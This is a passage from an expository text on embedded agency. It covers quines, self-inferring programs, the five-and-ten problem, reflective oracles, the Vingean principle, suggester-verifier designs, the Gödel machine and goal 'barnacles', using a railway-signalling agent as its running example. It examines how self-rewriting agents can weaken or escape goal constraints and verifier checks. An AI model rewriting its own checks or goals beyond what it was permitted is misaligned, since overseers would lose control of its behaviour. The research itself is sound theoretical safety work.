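A quined description can also become false. Suppose a technician changes the last line of the Python program to `print(2 * len(me))` and forgets to change the template. The program now prints 134, but `me` still contains the old source code. Quining therefore gives an agent a description of the program its programmers intended. If others can change its code, the agent should compare this description with the code in its memory.

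Quining also does not show that a program is reliable. A parent whose successor is an exact copy has the successor's complete text, but it still needs a reason to believe that the theory they both use in their proofs is sound.

### A program that infers its own source code

An agent could also learn about itself from evidence. Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, wrote a program that repeatedly guesses its own source code using only its earlier guesses. They call it a "gauguine", after the painter Paul Gauguin. They describe a quine as a nativist, since its self-description is built in, and a gauguine as an empiricist, since it has to learn one.

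The gauguine starts with a grammar that generates possible programs, each with some initial probability. For each program, it calculates how likely that program was to make each past guess, given only the guesses before it. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws its next guess from them and adds that guess to the list of past guesses, without ever learning whether any guess was right.

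Chandra and colleagues found that the agent almost always guessed its own source code within 15 attempts. Its first guess was typically a "wild guesser", a program that ignores all past guesses and draws each new one at random. This is a reasonable mistake because the wild guesser is very simple. A more sophisticated but still wrong theory, which treats the past guesses as independent, was ahead of the correct program for about the first seven guesses. The correct program took the lead at around the tenth guess.

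Wrong guesses can be informative because different programs make different mistakes. Suppose the wild guesser starts out 10,000 times as probable as the correct program, but the correct program is ten times as likely to produce each observed guess. After four guesses, the two are equally probable. The information comes from running the program, since each run produces a new fact about how it behaves. Chandra and colleagues contrast this with language models, which deteriorate when trained on their own output. In their explanation, a language model lacks the information that the text is its own, so it can't use that fact to interpret it.

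Chandra and colleagues respond to the obvious objection that the grammar already contains the answer. They reply that the grammar also generates many other programs and gives the right one only a tiny initial probability. They add that something has to be built in, because a program that had to learn its grammar would need a grammar of grammars, and so on.

The gauguine fits the naturalistic principle better than a quine because it studies itself the way it might study any other program. But it takes several attempts to learn what a quine has from the start, and it searches a small language suited to the task. It also assumes that the same program made all the guesses, which would be false for an agent that had rewritten itself between them.

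### The five-and-ten problem

Detailed self-knowledge can make an agent worse at choosing. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The universe is a short program that sets U equal to A, and quining gives the agent and the universe access to each other's source code. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that works as follows:

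1. Search for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If there is a proof with x greater than y, take $5.
3. Otherwise, take $10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes $5, even though it seems that it should take $10, since $5 is never the better choice. To see why, let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

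1. Suppose P is provable. The agent eventually finds a proof of P and takes $5.
2. Then A = 5 and U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. "A = 10" is false. In ordinary logic, "if B then C" is true whenever B is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's theory can reproduce this reasoning, which means it proves □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves □P → P also proves P.
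6. So P is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, and P is true because the agent does take $5. The agent's mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what would happen if it took $10. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent would only confirm a true statement.

Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. To work out the expected utility of an action, an agent usually adds up probability times utility over the cases in which it takes that action, then divides by the total probability of those cases. If it is certain that it won't take the action, it divides zero by zero. The UDT rule has the same problem once the agent can work out its own answer.

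One possible fix is for the agent to look for short proofs first and take whichever action they show to be better. This works in this tiny universe, where there is a very short proof that taking $10 leads to $10. But spurious proofs can also be short. If someone rewrites the universe as a complicated program that behaves identically, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays about the same length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

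Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own action, since no real agent can be certain that its hardware will work. This avoids the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible conclusions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do other terrible things too. The agent therefore concludes that going right is dangerous and keeps going left, even if the right path is safe. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't rule out spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the usual way when it reasons about that case.

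With *epsilon-exploration*, the agent actually takes each action some of the time, so it can learn the consequences from experience. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. A simple way to ensure this is to make it take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. An agent that takes the $5 in 2 per cent of cases loses only 10 cents per decision on average, but if the signalling program explores, a single green light could cause a crash.

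Exploration can also mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. An agent that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made it a policy, would never get the job.

From outside, we can see that taking the $10 is right by imagining the agent replaced with one that takes it. But this treats the agent as a replaceable part separate from the rest of the world, which is the Cartesian picture again. People can choose correctly without this picture. A person who knows she will take the $10 may make an absurd prediction, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", and still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody yet understands how people do this.

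### Reflective oracles

Quining gives an agent its own source code, but not a prediction of what a world containing that agent will do. In Matching Pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be consistent, because one player would always do better by switching. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish.

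Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. A question consists of a program T, an input x and a number p between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, and the answer is 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the version from Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, an oracle O is reflective if two conditions hold for every question:

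- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, then O answers 0.

These are T's probabilities when it runs with O. If neither condition applies, O may answer at random. For example, suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. O must answer 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above 0.7. When p is from 0.5 to 0.7, O can give either answer.

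Suppose a program D obtains its own source code by quining, queries O on whether D will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then outputs 0 if O returns 1 and 1 if O returns 0. Let r be the probability that O returns 1, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

- If 1 − r is greater than 1/2, O must always answer 1. Then r = 1 and D never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − r is less than 1/2, D outputs 0 with probability greater than 1/2, so O must always answer 0. Then r = 0 and D always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.
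- If 1 − r is exactly 1/2, neither condition applies, and O can answer 1 half the time.

So every reflective oracle gives each answer to this question with probability 1/2, and D outputs 1 half the time. The predicted probability is correct, even though nobody can predict the result of a particular run.

With such an oracle, an agent can choose between two actions, 0 and 1, by asking a single question. Suppose action 0 earns $20, with utility 1, and action 1 earns $15, with utility 0.75. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

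(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2 and takes the action that matches the answer. Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. The same method works when the world contains other agents of this kind. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that the agents then play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, using randomness from the oracle.

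These agents don't solve the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a program describing what would happen after each action, including actions it won't take. The five-and-ten problem leaves open how an embedded agent could find the right program.

### Learning about a world with equally powerful agents

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of its hypotheses can contain another AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, call this "a pretty fundamental flaw". Game theorists call a similar difficulty the *grain of truth problem*. An agent can learn how the other players behave only if its prior gives their actual policies positive probability.

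Leike and colleagues illustrate the problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is another such policy, so each player's policy is among those the other considers. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may not be a policy they consider.

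Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains every computable policy and the best responses to mixtures of policies in the class. An agent can then have a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). This doesn't guarantee that the agent will act well. In an unknown environment, it may avoid actions that could do permanent damage and so never learn which ones are safe. Leike and colleagues showed that agents converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*. Such agents pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act for a while as if it were true.

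They also showed that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, which means that an ordinary program can produce answers that approach the oracle's over time, but there is no general way to tell how close they are at any given point. In each round, the program considers more questions, runs the machines in them for longer, and drops any set of answers that turns out to be inconsistent. Leike and colleagues deduce from this that no program can use reflective oracles to decide whether any given program halts, because the random answers obscure some of the information it would need.

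Newer work has extended these results. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) generalises reflective oracles from binary symbols to larger alphabets, with separate types for actions and percepts. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and simpler universes start out more probable. Two similar agents take less code to describe than two different ones, so these agents expect others like them to behave as they do.

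This changes what they do in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which treats the other player's choice as fixed, so each would betray its twin. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's choice cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends cooperation as rational for an embedded agent, although betrayal is the only rational choice in classical game theory.

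A reflective oracle also helps an agent that learns its own source code. Wyeth notes that his self-reflective version of AIXI never assigns probability 0 to any finite history, so it never has to divide by zero. But it may become almost certain of its next action, and he leaves open how that would affect its choices.

The definition doesn't fully determine a reflective oracle's answers. For example, a program C might query the oracle O on whether C will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 1 if O answers yes and 0 if it answers no. A reflective oracle can make C output 1 always, never or half the time. Which of these happens depends on the oracle, not on C's source code. Similarly, the oracle determines which equilibrium is played in a game with several, since Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

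Two 2026 papers deal with different parts of this freedom. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) requires a single threshold q for each program and input, so that the oracle answers 1 whenever p is below q and 0 whenever p is above it. For the earlier program that runs forever with probability 0.2, q could be 0.6. The oracle would then treat the program as one that always halts and outputs 1 with probability 0.6. This gives consistent predictions for programs that may never halt, but q can still differ between oracles.

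*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses predictions that affect their own truth, such as a public forecast that people act on. Its oracle returns a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The paper proves that a non-empty self-consistent set always exists, and that it contains only the usual single probability if the prediction doesn't affect the event. An agent that uses this oracle doesn't have to choose arbitrarily between self-fulfilling predictions, but it needs a further rule for making decisions with a set of probabilities.

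A more basic limitation, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, is that agents with reflective oracles have unlimited computing power and so know all the consequences of their beliefs. Such a parent could find the probability of every action its successor might take, which no real parent can do.

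## The Vingean principle: approving a successor without foreseeing its actions

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. None of its programmers could have done the same. If one of them had been able to foresee Deep Blue's every move, she could have beaten Kasparov herself by playing those moves. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses this example to explain the Vingean principle. The programmers decided to run Deep Blue without knowing its moves, Kasparov's replies or the final position. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, which gave them good reason to expect that it would try to win.

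"Foresee" here means working out a move in time to use it. Deep Blue's programmers had the complete program, so in principle they could have calculated its moves by hand. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, and a person spending one second on each would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search.

### Predicting actions and predicting results

Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner, but can't predict the grandmaster's tenth move. Predicting the win depends on knowing the grandmaster's goal and skill. Similarly, a parent may not know which signals its successor will turn green on Tuesday morning, but still have good reason to believe that no two trains will share a section of track.

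Predictions about results can be wrong. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997, and it had lost a whole match to him the year before. Its programmers knew what it was aiming for, but not whether it would succeed. A proof-based parent needs a stronger guarantee, a proof that the result will meet the goal. This is easiest to get for a modest goal that is met even if the successor's search finds nothing, which is why default outcomes matter so much in these designs.

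The same limit applies when an agent depends on a more powerful system that it didn't build. *Formal Methods for Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar, 2017) notes that an agent can reason only abstractly about successors or peers more powerful than itself. The limit even applies to an agent that changes nothing. Arbital gives the example of a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute. The program wouldn't do so if it expected its further thoughts to be aimed at losing, but it can't know those thoughts in advance, because then it wouldn't need the extra minute.

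### The cost of checking every reply

Suppose a parent ignores the principle and checks its successor's reply to everything the successor might observe. The junction has ten sections of track, and a sensor in each one reports whether it is occupied. One reading is therefore ten bits long, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible readings. The successor's reply can depend on all the readings so far, so after five readings the parent has to cover

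2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵

histories. At a million histories per second, this takes almost 36 years. A sixth reading multiplies the time by 1,024. For each history, the parent also has to work out what the successor would do, which means repeating the successor's own search.

Many of these histories are impossible, since a train can't jump from one end of the junction to the other. But leaving them out only delays the problem. If four readings can follow any reading, the number of histories reaches 2⁵⁰ after 25 readings instead of after five. The updateless agents that Demski and colleagues study have a similar problem if they choose a whole policy at once.

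### Keeping the successor's actions inside quantifiers

A *quantifier* is a phrase such as "for every" or "there is", and logicians write "for every b" as ∀b. Arbital's design rule, which follows from the Vingean principle, is that a parent should refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. The parent's argument may rely on "every action the successor takes has a proof behind it", but not on "the successor will turn signal 7 green at noon".

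For a successor A₂ that acts only on proofs in the theory T, the central statement is

Built(A₂) → ∀b (Do(b) → □(Do(b) → G))

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Built(A₂) → | If the parent builds the successor, then |
| ∀b | for every action b, |
| Do(b) → | the successor takes b only if |
| □(Do(b) → G) | T contains a proof that the goal G holds if the successor takes b |

The parent can prove this statement by reading the successor's code. It has to show that only one part of the program can send out an action, and that this part runs only after a proof has passed the check. The argument is the same length whether the successor has ten possible actions or ten billion.

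The condition uses "only if" because the successor may have proofs for several actions and take just one, or may find no proof and do nothing. Inside the box, b stands for the name of one particular action, such as turning signal 7 green. The successor has to prove something about that action, not a general claim about whatever it decides to do, which would require it to reason about its own reasoning before every action.

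The parent can still use detailed knowledge in this form. For example, it can prove that for every action b the successor takes, b is not "cut the power to the cabinet". It may even predict a particular action if that is easy. But a design that requires such predictions will fail once the successor becomes hard to predict.

### Two registers

Suppose an agent can write to two registers, memory cells that each hold a number. It earns $20 if the numbers it writes add up to 8 and multiply to 12. It gets $0 if it leaves the registers untouched, and it loses $1,000 if it writes anything else. An agent that guesses would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time to break even.

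Most people quickly see that 2 and 6 work. But suppose that the parent hasn't found the answer and wants to build a successor to look for it. Let G be the goal of not losing money, which the default outcome of leaving the registers alone already meets. The successor's program could be:

1. Search for two numbers, m and n, and a proof in T that writing them meets G.
2. If a proof turns up and passes the check, write m and n.
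3. If time runs out first, leave the registers untouched.

The parent can then argue as follows.

| Step | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every m and n, the successor writes them only if T contains a proof that doing so loses no money. | The successor's code |
| 2 | For every m and n, if T contains such a proof, writing them loses no money. | **Trust in the successor's proofs** |
| 3 | Whatever numbers the successor writes, it loses no money. | Steps 1 and 2 |
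| 4 | If the successor writes nothing, it loses no money. | The rules for payment |
| 5 | If the parent builds the successor, no money is lost. | Steps 3 and 4 |

The numbers 2 and 6 don't appear in this argument. It guarantees only that the successor won't lose money, not that it will gain the hoped-for $20.

Step 2 is the only step the parent can't get from the successor's code. The code shows that the successor acts on proofs, but not that what it proves is true. Anyone who believes the axioms of T will readily accept step 2, but a parent that reasons in T has to prove it in T, and the Löbian obstacle makes that impossible if T is consistent.

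In this example, the parent could avoid step 2 by having the successor check the two numbers, by adding and multiplying them, before writing them. T can prove that the usual routines for addition and multiplication are correct, so the parent could prove that any pair that passes the check wins the $20. This works because a short calculation settles the question before the successor acts. A successor that has to decide whether a new timetable will keep trains apart for the next year has no such calculation. It would need a general argument about the timetable, and the parent would have to trust that argument.

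### The suggester-verifier design

The register program has a search that can be as unreliable as it likes, because a separate check stands between it and the registers. Fallenstein and Soares turn this idea into a general design called the *suggester-verifier*. It includes a *fallback policy*, which gives a default action for every observation. The *suggester* is a program that tries to improve on the default. After an observation o, it proposes an action a with a proof in T that

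EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Here EU is the expected utility of an action after that observation, and fallback(o) is the default action. The verifier checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. If the proof is invalid or the suggester returns an error, the agent takes the default action. EU again only needs to be defined, but the suggester and the fallback policy have to be programs that can run.

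Suppose an express train is waiting at the junction and the default action, keeping every signal red, has an expected utility of 0.4. The suggester proposes a green signal worth 0.7 with a valid proof, so the agent turns the signal green. Later the suggester proposes an action worth 0.9, but line 212 of the proof is wrong. The agent keeps the signals red, as it would if the action were dangerous, and forgoes 0.5 in expected utility.

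Fallenstein and Soares connect the design with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The suggester is meant to make the system beneficial, and a fallback policy of doing nothing is meant to keep it from being destructive. The suggester could be a program that nobody understands, but safety would then depend entirely on the theory T, the verifier and the definition of EU. For example, if T were inconsistent, a suggester that found the contradiction could get any action past the verifier.

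One of the actions the suggester can propose is to install a new suggester-verifier. In the earlier example of an upgrade to the signalling program, the parent used the fact that the new version's responses to light and heavy traffic were worth 0.9 and 0.5. If the new version is a suggester-verifier, the parent needs to know only what its default actions are worth. Suppose these values are 0.6 and 0.4. With the same chances of water damage and of each kind of traffic as before, an upgrade that always took the default actions would be worth

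0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.47

If the parent's own default action is worth 0.45, it can argue for the upgrade as follows:

1. From the code, for every observation, the new version either takes its default action or has a proof that another action is at least as good.
2. If those proofs are right, the new version does at least as well as its default actions, whatever it observes.
3. So the upgrade is worth at least 0.47, which is more than 0.45.

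The second step again requires trust. If the parent can take that step, it can approve the upgrade without learning that its true value is 0.65. But the fallback policy needs careful design. If the new default actions were worth only 0.3 each, the argument would guarantee just 0.29, and the parent couldn't use it to approve the same upgrade.

### The Gödel machine

Fallenstein and Soares based their design on the *Gödel machine*, an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards, whatever is known about the environment, and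 the utility function. The software can contain a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine, a program that prints its own source code, can exist.

The machine changes itself like this:

1. The proof searcher tries out many small programs that construct proofs. They can extend a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, none of which allows an invalid step.
2. One of these programs may also write a complete replacement for the machine's software, called *switchprog*.
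3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a *target theorem*, which states that switching to switchprog at a certain time has higher utility than continuing with the present software.
4. If it is, and there is still time, the machine waits for that moment and hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present software, it also keeps searching for better rewrites, so a proof that switching is better takes into account every rewrite it might otherwise have found later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is "globally optimal", but only in the sense that it is better than waiting, given the machine's axioms and proof searcher. A machine with different axioms might have found a much better rewrite.

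His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but for the machine's rewrites to be as good as the theorem claims, the target theorems it proves must also be true.

A Gödel machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove is one. Schmidhuber isn't worried about this, because he thinks that if no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". But I. J. Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on proof, and engineers regularly adopt better designs because of test results.

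| | Suggester-verifier | Gödel machine |
|---|---|---|
| What a proposal has to match or beat | The default action | The machine's own future if it keeps its present software |
| What the proof has to show | At least as good | Strictly better |
| What happens without a proof | The agent takes the default action | The machine keeps running its present software |
| How the model treats time | One large decision at a time | Every processor step, including the time spent on proofs |

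Fallenstein and Soares show that a Gödel machine is roughly a suggester-verifier whose fallback policy is to turn itself into another suggester-verifier with the same fallback policy. The machine can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that its unchanged self will derive a contradiction. The verifier would then accept any proposal, and it might accept the best possible policy by luck. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better, the machine would have to show that the rewrite beats even this outcome. A fallback policy of keeping all the signals red avoids this particular problem, because its value doesn't depend on what anyone can prove.

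The argument also casts doubt on an apparently easy case. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber suggests that it may be simple to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to make the change. The machine would only have to show which option had the higher utility, without calculating either one, which is the kind of abstract reasoning the Vingean principle calls for. But it would still have to rule out the possibility that the slower version would do better through a lucky contradiction, and Schmidhuber gives no formal proof that it could. The same paper has a relaxed version in which the change only has to be at least as good as continuing, but the machine would still have to put a limit on how well it might do unchanged.

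### Successors with new sensors

A successor may also know facts that its parent doesn't. Suppose A₂ has a sensor in section 4 and the parent has none. T alone can't prove that it is safe to send a train into section 4, because that depends on what is there at the time. A₂ must be able to use the sensor's reading in a proof, and the parent has to approve this without knowing what the reading will be.

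The simplest way is to put the reading into the statement that A₂ has to prove. Let Sees(o) mean that A₂ has observed o, and let ∧ mean "and". The parent's statement about A₂ then becomes

Built(A₂) → ∀o ∀b (Sees(o) ∧ Do(b) → □(Sees(o) ∧ Do(b) → G))

In words, whatever A₂ observes, it takes an action only if T contains a proof that this action, after that observation, achieves the goal. If o stands for a history of readings, this one line covers all 2⁵⁰ histories from the earlier example. The parent still has to trust the proofs, but it needs no extra logical assumption, because the observation is another premise, which is true whenever A₂ has observed o.

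The Gödel machine takes a more direct approach. One of its instructions copies part of the machine's memory into a proof as a new theorem, along with the time. For example, the theorem might state that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The machine doesn't need to derive this theorem. It can use the same instruction to run a program and record the output, which is sometimes faster than proving what the output will be. Schmidhuber adds a safeguard because some parts of memory may change while the instruction is reading them.

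This approach makes the parent's reasoning harder because the successor's theory grows with every reading. The box in the parent's statement refers to proofs in T, but A₂ also uses facts that weren't in T when the parent approved it. The parent would have to reason about every theory A₂ might come to use, and it would need some assurance that the added theorems are true. A single false theorem could contradict the rest of the theory and let A₂ prove anything. With the first approach, a wrong record only gives A₂ a false premise for that decision. A₂ may still act badly, but the mistake doesn't become part of T.

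Under both approaches, the sensor can report that section 4 is empty when it isn't. Suppose the sensor is wrong once in every 10,000 readings. An axiom that the sensor is always right would make T unsound, but without one, A₂ can't prove from the reading that the trains will stay apart, so it keeps the signals red forever. A goal that must hold with certainty is therefore a poor fit for an agent that relies on real sensors.

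An alternative is to prove statements about probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares include all uncertainty about the environment in the definition of EU, so a proof only has to compare two expected values. Schmidhuber's axioms include probability theory, and one of his examples is a theorem that a certain pattern will appear in the machine's input within 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998. But the parent then has to trust the successor's probabilities as well as its proofs, which may be difficult if the successor has a new kind of sensor. A parent that has never used a camera can refer to a camera image as a string of bits, but it may have no axioms that connect those bits with trains. The successor would have to learn the connection from experience, and the formalism doesn't specify how the parent should judge what the successor learns.

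### Small changes that the parent can check directly

Most changes that programmers make to software are small, so one might object that an agent rarely needs any of this and could just check each change directly.

A program can sometimes approve a successor without trusting the proofs that the successor will find later. Suppose a railway signalling program wants to replace a routine that sorts trains by arrival time with a faster one. It can prove that the two routines produce the same result for every possible list, and this proof doesn't depend on any of the successor's later proofs. For some routines, the program could test every case. A computer can test all 65,536 input pairs for a routine with two 8-bit inputs in a fraction of a second. With two 32-bit inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second.

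*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. A person, a language model or a search program proposes a change to an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. Each proposal must come with a proof that the change is a *conservative extension*, which roughly means that it can add new behaviour but must preserve what already works. A small trusted checker then accepts or rejects the proposal. In one example, the change gives a meaning to expressions that use a number as a function, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The expression (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3, so the checker accepts the change. It rejects another change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6.

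Amin's system shows that checking changes one at a time can work if each change preserves a fixed property, because the property then survives any number of changes. But this kind of rule excludes many of the improvements an agent would most want. An upgrade to a chess program is useful because it plays different moves from the old version in the same positions, so a rule that preserved every existing move would reject it. To approve the upgrade, the parent would have to show that the new moves are better in general without checking each one, which is the Deep Blue problem again.

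Allowing small losses doesn't work well either, because the losses compound. If each change may reduce performance by up to 0.1 per cent, a thousand changes can leave the agent with only about 37 per cent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of its original performance.

The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effects. Changing one line in the sorting routine may affect only its speed, while changing one line in the verifier can affect every later action. In Amin's system, the rules for accepting changes can change only if a checker one level up approves, and the program that checks the proofs remains trusted throughout. An agent that can rewrite all its software may want to replace that program too. It can prove that a faster proof checker accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. That shows the two are equally reliable, but it doesn't show that the statements they accept are true, which a parent needs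 if it must prove that its successor will achieve the goal.

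## The naturalistic principle: one rule for changes inside and outside the agent

Suppose the signalling program is too slow when two express trains approach the junction at once. It could rewrite its search routine, order a faster processor, or ask the railway to move the signals further apart to give it more time. Under the naturalistic principle, it compares these options only by how well each would keep the trains apart, regardless of whether the change is to its code, its hardware or the track.

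The principle has three parts:

1. The agent's own hardware is a resource like any other. The program should spend money on more memory only if this helps the trains more than spending it on a better sensor would.
2. The agent forms beliefs about itself in the same way as other beliefs. If a signal lamp that fails one test in a hundred counts as unreliable, so does a memory chip with the same record.
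3. The agent judges changes to itself by their consequences, with the same criterion of action as for anything it does outside.

A design can satisfy one part of the principle and violate another. For example, a program might judge every upgrade by its effect on the trains but assume its own memory never fails.

### Barnacles on the goal

Designers have a good reason to want a special rule for internal changes. The ordinary criterion only requires a successor to achieve the goal G, and a successor can do that while also imposing an unwanted requirement B on itself. For example, B might be that signal 7 stays red on Sundays. The successor then acts only when it can prove

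Do(b) → G ∧ B

Whatever achieves both G and B also achieves G, so if the parent can approve a successor that aims at G, it can approve one that aims at both with a single extra step. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an addition like B a *barnacle*, after the shellfish that grow on ships' hulls and slow them down.

An agent can pick up a barnacle more easily than it can remove one. The new version's goal is G ∧ B, so it can't approve a successor that aims only at G unless it can prove that this successor will also respect B. But it can approve a successor that adds another requirement. Suppose each generation adds a barnacle that rules out 2 per cent of the remaining safe actions. About 36 per cent of the original safe actions are left after 50 generations, and less than 2 per cent after 200. Eventually the program may have no permitted action left and keep every signal red, which still meets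 G because the trains stay apart.

This happens because a yes-or-no goal gives no credit for letting more trains through. With a utility function that counts trains, the program could measure how much the barnacle reduces utility. The theorem about realistic agents, which score the future with their present utility function, implies that an optimal agent of this kind would accept only barnacles that don't reduce utility by that function. But a criterion that only sets a minimum doesn't help much. If the default action is worth 0.45, an upgrade worth 0.65 passes, and so does the same upgrade with a barnacle that reduces its value to 0.5. An agent whose choices fall slightly short of the best could also accept many barnacles, each with a negligible effect on its own.

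### Hard-wiring the goal

Designers could instead require every successor to contain an exact copy of G, or put G in memory that the program can't change, which may seem simpler. In the model by Everitt and colleagues, each action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the next policy. The most extreme restriction is to leave only one policy to choose from, which gives a standard agent that can't modify itself. A less extreme rule would allow any policy that contains the original text of G.

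Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise several problems with such rules. The first is that the designers have to say what counts as internal. Suppose the signalling program buys a second processor. A technician connects it, and the program uses it to store old timetables. A month later, the program moves a small part of its proof search there, and by the end of the year the new processor does most of the search.

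If the processor becomes internal when the technician connects it, the strict rule doesn't apply to the decision to buy it, even though that decision determines what the program will later run on. If it becomes internal only when it takes over part of the search, the rule doesn't cover the timetables, although a mistake in them could affect the program's decisions. A rented computer in another city might do the same work without being in the signal cabinet. The program can avoid drawing a line between internal and external if it evaluates, at every stage, how the processor would affect the trains.

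Another problem is that the effect of a goal's text depends on the code that interprets it. Suppose the hard-wired goal is "no two trains are ever in the same section". The program needs a map of where the sections begin and end, and a routine to turn sensor readings into positions. If an update to the map divides section 4 into 4a and 4b, the program will allow one train in each half, which it used to forbid, even though the text of the goal hasn't changed.

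To rule this out, the designers would have to forbid changes to the map, the sensor routine and every other part that gives the text its meaning. Each of these restrictions would limit how much the agent can learn or improve. The map has to change when the railway builds new track, and better sensor processing might prevent accidents. The rule would also forbid some harmless changes, such as replacing the text with a table that the program can read faster.

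A stricter rule for internal changes also fails to bind an agent that can change itself through outside objects. An embedded agent is made of ordinary parts, so some actions that count as external will end up changing it, and the strict rule won't cover them. The model by Everitt and colleagues excludes this possibility by assuming that a move in the world never changes the policy. An agent's designers could count every action that might affect the agent as internal, but they would then have to apply the strict rule to a large and uncertain part of its ordinary work.

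Protected copies can still be useful despite these objections. A read-only copy of G can help the program detect that a power surge has corrupted its working copy, and an agent with a single criterion might install one for that reason. But the copy can't replace assessing what a change would do.

### A more permissive rule for internal changes

A designer could also split the rule in the opposite direction and ask less of internal changes than of outside actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show that this makes the Löbian obstacle easy to avoid. Let C(b) mean that action b meets the criterion. Their two-part rule is then

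C(b) ↔ [Ext(b) → (Do(b) → G)] ∧ [Int(b) → (Do(b) → ∀c (Do(c) → □C(c)))]

and the agent takes b only if it has a proof of C(b) in its theory T.

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ext(b) → (Do(b) → G) | If b is an outside action, taking it achieves the goal. |
| Int(b) → (Do(b) → …) | If b is an internal change, making it has the following result: |
| ∀c (Do(c) → □C(c)) | from then on, the agent takes an action c only if T contains a proof that c meets this same criterion. |

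C appears on both sides of the definition, but on the right it is inside a box, where it refers to the number that encodes a formula. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such a C exists.

For simplicity, suppose that each signal setting either keeps the trains apart or doesn't, whatever happens later. The signalling program wants to install a new version that uses the same theory and the same rule. It can reason like this:

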